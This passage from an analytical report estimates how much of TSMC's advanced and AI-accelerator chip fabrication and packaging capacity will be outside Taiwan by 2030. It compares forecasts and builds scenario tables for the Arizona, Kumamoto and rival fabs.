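Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, made a similar estimate five days after Kung. He expected less than 15 percent of TSMC's advanced processes to be in the US by the end of President Trump's term in January 2029 (Focus Taiwan, *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029*, 2026). He based this on the Arizona schedule and TSMC's total output of advanced chips, and thought the third Arizona fab was unlikely to be in mass production by then. He didn't define "advanced" and may have had the ministry's figure in mind.

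### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The table lists each forecast and what it covers. The last column compares only the US and Taiwan, so it isn't affected by differences in how forecasters treat South Korea, Japan and China.

| Forecast | Covers | Target year | Taiwan | US | US capacity per 100 units in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May 2024 | All companies, 16nm and below | 2027 | 55% | not known | not known |
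| TrendForce, March 2025 | All companies, probably 16nm and below | 2030 | 58% | 22% | 38 |
| TrendForce, reported December 2025 | All companies, probably 16nm and below | 2030 | 55% | 28% | 51 |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | TSMC, all nodes | 2035 | over 80% | 6% | under 8 |
| Economics ministry, January 2026 | 5nm and below, companies not stated | 2030 | 85% | 15% | 18 |
| Economics ministry, January 2026 | 5nm and below, companies not stated | 2036 | 80% | 20% | 25 |
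| Lien, January 2026 | TSMC, "advanced" | early 2029 | not given | under 15% | not known |

Most of the gap between TrendForce's March 2025 forecast and the ministry's is probably due to definitions, because TrendForce counts other companies' capacity as well as TSMC's. In 2021, the US had about 15 units of advanced capacity for every 100 in Taiwan, none of it TSMC's. If those other companies' US capacity grows as fast as Taiwan's until 2030, it will still make up 15 of the 38 units per 100 in Taiwan that TrendForce forecasts for the US. The remaining 23 would come from TSMC's Arizona fabs and any faster growth at Samsung and Intel, which is not far from the ministry's 18.

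The same subtraction leaves 36 of the 51 units in TrendForce's later forecast, twice the ministry's figure. This gap is harder to explain by differences in definition. TrendForce must have expected American rivals to grow much faster than Taiwan, or the Arizona fabs to be built sooner.

There is some evidence that TrendForce came to expect faster expansion in Arizona. In March 2025, it expected the three newest fabs in the plan to start mass production after 2030. *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (Electronics360, January 2026), which credits TrendForce, describes fabs 3 to 6 as all "aimed for production by 2030". TSMC has given a similar date only for fab 3, and it has not started building fab 6.

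All these forecasts also predate the expansion plans that TSMC has announced for Arizona and Taiwan since spring 2026. Expansion in Arizona would raise the overseas share and expansion in Taiwan would lower it, so the forecasts could be too high or too low.

### A calculation for 2nm and below

The formula is simple:

share outside Taiwan = capacity abroad ÷ (capacity abroad + capacity in Taiwan)

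On a rough calculation using only figures from TSMC and the press, TSMC seems to be on course to have 30 percent of its capacity at 2nm and below outside Taiwan by 2030. At its planned growth rate, its 2nm capacity would reach about 260,000 wafers per month in two years. Thirty percent of that is 78,000, or about three full fabs of 25,000 each, and TSMC has started work on three Arizona fabs at 2nm and below.

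The dates in this sum don't match, though. The 260,000 figure is for the end of 2028, when Arizona will have little or no 2nm capacity. By the time three Arizona fabs are full, Taiwan will have added two or more years of new capacity, including its first A14 fabs.

A better estimate uses the same date, 31 December 2030, for capacity inside and outside Taiwan. Based on construction schedules, Arizona's capacity would then be 12,500 wafers per month in a slow case, 40,000 in a central case and 75,000 in a fast case. Kumamoto adds nothing because it will make 3nm chips, which this estimate does not count as leading-edge.

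Taiwan's capacity is harder to estimate. The next table starts from the Tom's Hardware estimate of 90,000 wafers and applies a percentage growth rate for 2027 and 2028, the years for which TSMC has published a target. For 2029 and 2030, it adds a fixed number of wafers each year because capacity can't keep growing at that rate.

| Taiwan at 2nm and below, wafers per month | Small | Central | Large |
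|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Growth per year, 2027 and 2028 | 45% | 60% | 70% |
| End of 2028 | 189,000 | 230,000 | 260,000 |
| Added per year, 2029 and 2030 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 70,000 |
| End of 2030, rounded | 220,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |

The growth rates after 2028 are assumptions, but the results can be compared with the fabs TSMC is known to be building. The small case equals the low estimate for the 11 known phases in Hsinchu, Kaohsiung and Taichung if all of them are full. The central case requires 12 full phases of 25,000, one more than the number known. That seems reasonable because some of TSMC's 13 planned plants may not be among the known phases.

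The large case would not need any extra fabs if Taiwanese phases are bigger than most estimates suggest. Ten full phases of 40,000 wafers per month would be enough. TSMC's 3nm plans are weak evidence for phases of this size. *Foundry 2.0*, an IDC analysis (Zeng, 2026), reports that TSMC has raised its 3nm target to 165,000 wafers per month. Its main 3nm site has four phases, so each would need to make about 41,000. But TSMC is also converting 5nm equipment to 3nm, which could account for much of the difference.

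With the central figures for both places, the share develops like this:

| End of year | Taiwan | Arizona | Share outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2027 | 144,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2028 | 230,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2029 | 265,000 | 12,500 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 300,000 | 40,000 | 12% |

"By 2030" is ambiguous because the share rises from under 5 percent at the start of 2030 to about 12 percent at the end. Over the year, Arizona would average about 26,000 wafers per month and Taiwan about 282,000. If all the fabs ran at full capacity, Arizona would start a little under 9 percent of the year's wafers at 2nm and below.

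The central figure also depends on keeping the leading-edge cut-off fixed at 2nm. If only A14 counted as leading edge, the overseas share at the end of 2030 would be zero, because fab 5 is not yet producing in the central case.

The next table combines each case for Arizona with each case for Taiwan.

| Share outside Taiwan, end of 2030 | Taiwan small (220,000) | Taiwan central (300,000) | Taiwan large (400,000) |
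|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona slow (12,500) | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Arizona central (40,000) | 15% | 12% | 9% |
| Arizona fast (75,000) | 25% | 20% | 16% |

The extremes of 3 and 25 percent are unlikely, because either would require Arizona or Taiwan to do very well while the other does badly. Strong demand for AI chips would encourage TSMC to build faster everywhere, and a slump would slow it down everywhere. If both do well or badly together, the share stays between 5 and 16 percent.

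Several factors could still change the share outside Taiwan. Chipmaking equipment is in short supply, so TSMC may have to choose which fabs get their tools first. Higher American tariffs could favour Phoenix, and a stricter Taiwanese rule on exporting technology would favour fabs in Taiwan.

### What moves the result most

The estimated share outside Taiwan in 2030 depends most on when the Arizona fabs open. It is 12 percent when every assumption is at its central value. The next table shows how it changes when one assumption varies and the others stay the same.

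| Assumption changed | Range tried | Share outside Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of Arizona fabs 3 and 4 | Slow to fast | 5% to 14% |
| Taiwan's capacity | 400,000 to 220,000 | 9% to 15% |
| Size of each Arizona fab | 20,000 to 30,000 | 10% to 14% |
| Arizona fab 5 | Not producing, or half full | 12% or 15% |

Timing has such a large effect because the end of 2030 falls in the middle of fab 4's ramp. If fabs 3 and 4 both start six months later than in the central case, the share drops from 12 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. The same delay would hardly change a forecast for the end of 2032, because both fabs should be full by then.

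Even if TSMC expanded very quickly in Arizona, the share would not reach 30 percent unless capacity in Taiwan was also lower than the central figure. If fabs 3 to 6 were all at full capacity by the end of 2030, well beyond the aim Electronics360 reported, they could process 100,000 wafers, at 25,000 each. That would be 25 percent of the total, assuming the central figure for Taiwan.

An error in the estimate of 25,000 wafers per full fab would greatly change the number of wafers but barely affect the share made outside Taiwan, as long as fabs are about the same size in both places. The central case has about 1.6 full fabs in Arizona and 12 in Taiwan, so the share is 12 percent whether a full fab produces 20,000 wafers or 40,000.

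The Arizona and Taiwanese fabs may not be the same size, however. SemiMedia reported in March 2025 that TSMC planned significantly lower output for its first three Arizona fabs than for its facilities in Taiwan. SemiMedia may have been comparing single fabs with large Taiwanese sites. But if a Taiwanese phase makes 40,000 wafers and an Arizona fab 25,000, the central estimate falls to about 8 percent.

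The starting figure of 90,000 could also be wrong. If it is 20 percent too high and growth is as expected, Taiwan will have about 240,000 at the end of 2030 and the overseas share will be 14 percent. If it is 20 percent too low, the share will be 10 percent. An error of this size affects the share less than the Arizona dates do.

### The same calculation for 3nm and below

Including 3nm roughly doubles TSMC's capacity abroad at the end of 2030 in the central case, but it also adds a great deal in Taiwan. The central estimate for Taiwan is the 165,000 target that Zeng reports plus 50,000 for the two new fabs in Tainan. The low estimate assumes that the target already includes those fabs, and the high estimate adds two more phases' worth of converted 5nm equipment.

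For Kumamoto, the low case has the first phase starting a year late, and the high case has an expansion half finished.

| Wafers per month, end of 2030 | Low share | Central | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 3nm | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Kumamoto, 3nm | 3,000 | 6,000 | 10,500 |
| Arizona, 2nm and below | 12,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |
| Total abroad | 35,500 | 71,000 | 115,500 |
| Taiwan, 3nm | 265,000 | 215,000 | 165,000 |
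| Taiwan, 2nm and below | 400,000 | 300,000 | 220,000 |
| Total in Taiwan | 665,000 | 515,000 | 385,000 |
| Share outside Taiwan | 5% | 12% | 23% |

The central share is again 12 percent. This is mostly a coincidence, because TSMC's 3nm capacity is split between Taiwan and the rest of the world in about the same proportions as capacity at its newer nodes. The range is narrower than at 2nm and below because the second Arizona fab should be full in every case.

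Including 3nm changes the share more in the years before 2030 than in 2030 itself. At the end of 2028, Arizona has no 2nm capacity in the central case, but its 3nm fab will be close to full capacity. TSMC's ability to make modern chips outside Taiwan in 2029 therefore looks much greater if 3nm counts.

Including 5nm as well allows a comparison with the economics ministry's figure. Arizona's first three fabs and the partly filled fourth would have capacity for 90,000 wafers per month. Taiwan would have its 515,000 plus any 5nm capacity TSMC has not converted, which could be from almost nothing to about 100,000. The United States would then have 13 to 15 percent of the two places' combined capacity, compared with the ministry's figure of 15 percent.

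This agreement is reassuring, but it holds only if the ministry counted TSMC alone. Adding one full Intel fab of 40,000 wafers per month would bring the American share to about 19 percent, assuming 50,000 wafers of 5nm capacity remain in Taiwan. Either the ministry left out rivals, or it expected TSMC's Arizona fabs to be slower than in the central case.

Kung's remark about Japan also fits a TSMC total of around 700,000 wafers per month at 5nm and below. According to Taipei Times, he said in February 2026 that an extra 3nm fab there would affect Taiwan's share by only 1 to 2 percentage points, which would be 7,000 to 14,000 wafers per month. Japan has since approved 6,000 for a first phase, and Taiwan has approved 15,000. The match isn't exact because Kung was talking about 2036, when the total should be larger.

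Lien's limit of 15 percent for early 2029 seems likely to hold. By then, the first two Arizona fabs should have a combined capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers per month, about 9 percent of TSMC's capacity at 5nm and below.

*U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (Tseng, Lin and Chao, 2026) reports that President Trump's figure of 50 percent was for the same date. Even if he meant all companies and all nodes, TSMC's scheduled construction would contribute very little toward that figure by then.

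### When the share reaches 30 percent

To have 30 percent of its capacity outside Taiwan, TSMC needs three wafers of capacity abroad for every seven in Taiwan. If Taiwan has the central figure of 300,000 wafers per month, TSMC needs about 129,000 abroad, or just over five full fabs of 25,000. If Taiwan has the small figure of 220,000, TSMC needs about 94,000 abroad, which is still more than Arizona has in the fast case. TSMC is therefore very unlikely to reach 30 percent at 2nm and below by the end of 2030.

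After that, the share outside Taiwan depends on how fast capacity grows in each place. The next table assumes that Taiwan keeps adding capacity at its 2029–2030 rate and that TSMC fills one new fab abroad each year, roughly the rate at which it has been starting fabs in Arizona.

| 2nm and below, wafers per month | Low share | Central | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, end of 2030 | 12,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 |
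| Taiwan, end of 2030 | 400,000 | 300,000 | 220,000 |
| Added abroad each year | 20,000 | 25,000 | 30,000 |
| Added in Taiwan each year | 70,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Share reaches 30 percent | Never | Late 2039 | Late 2031 |

In the low case, 20,000 of every 90,000 wafers of new capacity, or 22 percent, are outside Taiwan, so the overall share can't rise above 22 percent however long TSMC keeps building.

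The central estimate, that the share outside Taiwan will reach 30 percent in 2039, assumes that Taiwan adds 35,000 wafers a year. The share would reach 30 percent in early 2037 if Taiwan added 25,000, and never if it added 60,000. Nobody can predict Taiwan's building rate in the 2030s that precisely, so the estimate shows little more than that the share will not reach 30 percent soon.

Under the same assumptions, the share for 3nm and below reaches that level in early 2033 in the high case and about 2045 in the central case, and again never reaches it in the low case. The percentage changes slowly because Taiwan already has a large amount of 3nm capacity.

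The size of the Phoenix site is another limit. At least two of the 12 plants planned there will be for packaging, according to a CNBC report that Deutscher cites in *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (2026). That leaves at most ten chipmaking fabs, two of which are for 3nm and older nodes. The remaining fabs, up to eight, would make chips at 2nm and below and produce about 200,000 wafers per month at full capacity.

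In the central case, Arizona would fill all eight in mid-2037, when Taiwan would have about 524,000 and the share outside Taiwan would be 28 percent. The share would then fall as Taiwan's capacity kept growing. To reach 30 percent in 2039, TSMC would need another two or three fabs, in Texas or elsewhere outside Taiwan.

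## How far Taiwan's share of AI chip production falls

Taiwan made roughly 95 percent of the processor dies for the main AI accelerators in 2026 and will probably make about 84 percent at the end of 2030. Its share of finished accelerators will fall less, because nearly all of them also go through Taiwan for packaging. Both percentages are rough calculations that exclude the chips China makes for itself.

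### Which fabs can make AI chips

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic in AI models. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of them. The table lists the nodes of their recent chips. Most of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. The last row is a data-centre CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside accelerators.

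| Chips | Node | First TSMC fab abroad that could make them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell | 4nm | Arizona fab 1, now |
| Google TPUv6, Amazon Trainium2 | 5nm | Arizona fab 1, now |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin, Google TPUv7, AMD MI350 | 3nm | Arizona fab 2, from Q3 2027 |
| AMD sixth-generation EPYC | 2nm | Arizona fab 3, from about March 2029 |

TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes Blackwell dies in volume. Kumamoto could make the 3nm chips too, but only from December 2028 and in small numbers.

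Nvidia's first 3nm accelerators are arriving in 2026, about four years after TSMC began volume production of 3nm. If Nvidia takes as long to adopt 2nm, 2nm will become its main node around the end of 2029, and A14 will not become its main node until after 2030. Competition could shorten the delay, and AMD has already announced 2nm dies for its MI450 accelerators. Either way, most accelerators made in 2030 will probably use 3nm or the 2nm family, which TSMC's second, third and fourth Arizona fabs are designed to make.

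A fab one node behind makes chips that need more electricity for the same work. TSMC expects A14 to use 25 to 30 percent less power than 2nm at the same speed, so a 2nm chip would use 33 to 43 percent more than its A14 equivalent. That matters a lot to a data centre with a limited power supply, but much less to a company that can't get enough chips. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a 4nm Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than several years earlier.

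### Where AI chips are made now

The most often quoted figure, 90 percent, sometimes describes TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's. CNAS uses it for TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips, including any made in Arizona. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives about the same figure for TSMC's share of the logic in AI chips.

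*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain bottlenecks, puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic at 92 percent, but its source dates from 2021, before TSMC's Arizona plant made any chips. Insurance Journal (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at only 62 percent, probably because it uses a much wider definition of "advanced", as TrendForce does.

Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 allow a rough calculation of where the dies for AI accelerators come from, which none of these figures shows. It divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up the result to include other chipmakers. This gives a world supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3nm to 5nm. Epoch AI then estimates how many chips the four big designers sold or held in stock, and converts these into wafers using the size of each die and the proportion of dies that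 work.

The four designers used about 12 percent of the supply, roughly 400,000 wafers that year or 33,000 a month. Epoch AI had to estimate prices, yields and chip sales, so the true number could be quite different. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that the data omit Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers.

Almost all of those 33,000 wafers a month came from Taiwan. Arizona's first Blackwell wafer appeared only in October 2025.

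TSMC expected its wafer shipments for AI accelerators to rise 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, an average of 82 percent a year. At that rate, the four designers would use about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Arizona fab 1 probably averaged about 20,000 wafers a month that year, of which Apple needed around 14,000. Arizona made 5 percent of the world's accelerator wafers if Nvidia got half of the remaining 6,000, and 10 percent if Nvidia got all of them.

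### Packaging still happens in Taiwan

A Blackwell accelerator has two large processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts them on a piece of silicon called an interposer, which carries data between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects the chip to the rest of the computer.

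All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity was still in Taiwan in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. Every Blackwell die made in Arizona therefore travels about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan's packaging plants stopped, Arizona could keep making wafers, but nobody could turn them into finished Blackwell chips.

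Packaging capacity is also harder for AI companies to take from other industries. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The designers can get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but other buyers use too little CoWoS capacity for outbidding them to add much.

Accounts differ on how tight packaging capacity is. In May 2026, CNAS cited an assessment by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CoWoS was "tight but easing". Two months later, Wei told investors that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (LSEG). He welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology, because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and can sell more if someone else packages the chips.

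Several companies plan to package AI chips or their memory in the United States:

| Site | Company | Plan | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoria, Arizona | Amkor | $7 billion campus in two phases, with up to 750,000 square feet of cleanroom | Early 2028 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | CoWoS and 3D stacking of chips | Before 2029 |
| New Mexico | Intel | Stacked packaging, so far for Intel's own products | Already operating |
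| West Lafayette, Indiana | SK hynix | $3.87 billion plant for packaging HBM | Second half of 2028 |

In June 2026, TSMC signed a 10-year agreement with Amkor, an American contractor that packages and tests chips. Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) describes the agreement as a framework for TSMC to buy packaging and testing services. It could help customers who want TSMC to handle the whole job, but it doesn't bring forward the opening of Amkor's Arizona plant, whose lead customers are Apple and Nvidia.

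Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million of its TPU accelerators in 2028. That would exceed analysts' forecast for Google's entire 2026 production, which CNAS reports they cut from 4 million chips to 3 million because of a shortage of CoWoS packaging. But if TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, these TPUs will still depend on the island for fabrication, though not for packaging.

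The Indiana plant matters more for American self-sufficiency than for independence from Taiwan. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM in South Korea, so an accelerator can avoid Taiwan without using American-made memory. Substrates are a more serious problem because their production is concentrated in Japan and Taiwan.

### How many accelerators could avoid Taiwan in 2030

The 2030 forecasts from TrendForce and Taiwan's economics ministry cover advanced capacity in general, so Taiwan's share of AI chip production must be calculated separately. The calculation has to include both wafer production and packaging, because an AI chip still depends on Taiwan if either step happens there.

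AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises a Taiwanese news report, says TSMC will double its CoWoS capacity from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. If TSMC keeps adding 65,000 a year, it will have 390,000 at the end of 2030. The calculation rounds this to 400,000 and uses it as the world total, which leaves only 10,000 wafers a month for other companies.

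These are packaging wafers, which hold interposers, and they can't be counted one for one against logic wafers. An interposer holds the memory as well as the processor, so fewer interposers than processors fit on a wafer. By Epoch AI's figures, AI chips needed about 540,000 packaging wafers and 400,000 logic wafers in 2025, or 1.35 to one. At that ratio, 400,000 packaging wafers a month would be enough for about 300,000 logic wafers a month.

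That is nine times the 2025 level and implies growth of about 55 percent a year. TSMC forecast similar growth in its AI revenue in January 2026, in the mid-to-high 50s percent a year over five years, and in July Wei said growth would be stronger than that. The accelerators would then use a little under half of TSMC's capacity at 5nm and below.

The next table compares that total with the capacity of TSMC's overseas fabs, using the low, central and high cases for Arizona and Kumamoto combined. The share of this capacity that goes to accelerators is an assumption, because Apple and other customers will want some too.

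| End of 2030, wafers per month | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC capacity abroad at 5nm and below | 55,500 | 96,000 | 145,500 |
| Part used for accelerators | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Accelerator wafers made abroad | 14,000 | 48,000 | 109,000 |
| Share of accelerator wafers made abroad | 5% | 16% | 36% |
| Packaging capacity outside Taiwan | 15,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Logic wafers this can package | 11,000 | 30,000 | 59,000 |
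| Share of accelerators that could avoid Taiwan | 4% | 10% | 20% |

The packaging row is the weakest because the published cost and floor area of Amkor's campus don't convert neatly into wafers. The central case assumes that all packaging plants outside Taiwan together match the capacity of AP8, a single TSMC plant in Tainan that should exceed 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. The high case assumes twice that. TSMC already has 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and is expanding several sites.

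About 10 percent of accelerators could therefore be both fabricated and packaged outside Taiwan at the end of 2030, compared with practically none in 2026. Even that share requires companies to coordinate the two steps well. If Intel packages Taiwanese dies in the United States while Arizona sends its dies to Taiwan for packaging, every accelerator still depends on Taiwan for one step, even though the United States can do both.

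Packaging is the tighter limit in all three cases. In the central case, Arizona and Kumamoto make 48,000 accelerator wafers a month, but plants outside Taiwan can package only 30,000. Adding capacity to package another 25,000 wafers a month would raise the share of production that could avoid Taiwan from 10 percent to 16 percent without a new fab. It would probably also cost less than a fab, since TSMC spends only 10 to 20 percent of its capital budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined.

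Data-centre CPUs are easier to package outside Taiwan, since most of them don't need CoWoS. For now, though, TSMC sends all the chips it makes in the United States to Taiwan for packaging, including simpler ones.

### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Chips from rivals' fabs can reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan without changing TSMC's own share. The largest such fab already in production is Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona, which makes chips on 18A, Intel's closest equivalent to 2nm. An Intel executive said in December 2025 that it could start more than 10,000 wafers a week. That is about 43,000 a month, slightly more than the central estimate for TSMC's Arizona capacity at 2nm and below in 2030.

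Very little of this capacity serves AI companies. The first 18A products are Intel's own Panther Lake laptop processor and Clearwater Forest server CPU. Only Clearwater Forest counts as AI logic, and only when it goes into an AI data centre. Tom's Hardware reports that outside customers brought in $307 million of Intel's $17.8 billion in manufacturing revenue in 2025, mostly for packaging. Intel doesn't expect 18A yields to reach normal industry levels until early 2027.

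Intel hopes to attract more outside customers with its next process, 14A, but probably won't have much capacity for it by 2028. DigiTimes forecasts that TSMC's A14 capacity that year will be at least 7.5 times Intel's 14A capacity. If TSMC has one full A14 fab with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month, Intel would have capacity for about 3,300 at most.

Samsung has a clearer AI customer, Tesla, for its new fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025, Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract, which Musk said was for making Tesla's AI6 chip. Tesla wants AI6 mainly for cars and robots, though Musk has also talked about using it in data centres. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government backing, plans to start mass-producing 2nm chips in Hokkaido in 2027, but it has no record of making chips in volume. Terafab would add to the total if Musk's companies build it.

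Suppose TSMC's rivals have 60,000 wafers a month of capacity comparable to 2nm at the end of 2030, with 40,000 at Intel and 20,000 at Samsung and Rapidus combined. Suppose also that TSMC has 40,000 abroad and 300,000 in Taiwan, as in the central case.

- TSMC's own share outside Taiwan stays at 12 percent.
- The world's share outside Taiwan is 100,000 out of 400,000, or 25 percent.
- If 10,000 of the rivals' wafers go into AI accelerators, the share of accelerator wafers made outside Taiwan rises from 16 percent to 19.

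TSMC's rivals double the share of all 2nm-class chips made outside Taiwan, but hardly change the share of accelerators made there. The accelerator share could rise if more AI companies design chips for Intel or Samsung. They would have to start soon to affect the share by 2030 if switching takes five years, as Wei estimates.

### A smaller share of a much larger number

Taiwan's share of accelerator production can fall while the damage from a stoppage there grows. The next table uses the central figures and counts only logic wafers.

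| Accelerator wafers | 2026 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| World total per month | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Made in Taiwan per month | 57,000 | 252,000 |
| Taiwan's share | 95% | 84% |
| Made elsewhere per month | 3,000 | 48,000 |
| Lost if Taiwan stops for three months | 171,000 | 756,000 |

Taiwan's share falls by 11 percentage points by 2030, but the number of wafers lost in a three-month stoppage more than quadruples. Taiwan's share would have to fall to 19 percent to keep that number unchanged. The financial loss could grow even faster if newer wafers sell for more.

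More optimistically, the same table shows the overseas fabs making 16 times as many accelerator wafers in 2030 as in 2026, and more than the whole world used in 2025. Each 2030 wafer will also do more computation than a 2025 wafer. If the world lost access to Taiwan's chips in 2030 and packaging weren't a problem, it could keep building AI data centres at least as fast as it did in 2025. The loss would still be a severe shock to companies that had planned for six times as many chips.

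Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before it ships and package them about 8 weeks before. If supply from Taiwan were cut off, chips that had already been packaged and left the island could therefore keep reaching customers for up to two months.

### What the overseas fabs would be worth in a crisis

Some customers already treat Arizona as insurance. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips made there cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan, but that a more resilient supply was worth the extra cost (TrendForce, *AMD CEO Says TSMC Arizona Chips Cost Up to 20% More*, 2025). TSMC says its Arizona yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*. TSMC also uses a common manufacturing system across its largest sites, which should make it easier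 to move a product between fabs, according to Tom's Hardware.

In an emergency, AI companies could also take wafers from phone makers. If all 96,000 wafers a month that TSMC can make abroad in the central case went to accelerators, AI companies would have 32 percent of their normal supply instead of 16 percent. They would first need designs qualified for those fabs, and the packaging plants could still handle only 30,000 wafers a month. Spare packaging capacity abroad would be especially valuable because it would let AI companies use more of the wafers those fabs can already make.

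Benard and Feith (2026), in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, argue against relying on Arizona's fabs, which they call "a down payment, not a solution". They say the United States would also need packaging, substrates, testing and the thousands of specialists who work close together in Taiwan, and they think this could take decades. Both are fellows at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and they were urging President Trump not to bargain over Taiwan at a summit with China, so they had a reason to stress how hard Taiwan is to replace. But their point about packaging is correct for 2026. The New York Times reported that June that packaging had made the United States more dependent on Taiwan than before (CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026)).

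The Arizona fabs might not keep running normally if production in Taiwan stopped. Patel and colleagues report that most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have not set up in Arizona, and that the site still relies largely on materials and engineering from Asia. Some of that comes from Japan and South Korea, but a war around Taiwan could disrupt shipping from those countries too. Local supply faults can also be expensive. When an outage at a gas supplier's Arizona plant sent impure gas into the fab, TSMC had to scrap wafers, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from about $140 million to $1.4 million.

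How much the overseas fabs would help depends on the type of disruption. If an earthquake closed some of Taiwan's fabs for a few weeks, Arizona could keep supplying its own customers, and Taiwan's surviving packaging plants could finish the dies. A blockade would cut off wafers, packaging and spare parts at the same time. In a blockade before 2028, Arizona would have almost nowhere to send its Blackwell dies for packaging. By the end of 2030, it could probably get more than half of its accelerator dies packaged outside Taiwan while its own supplies lasted.
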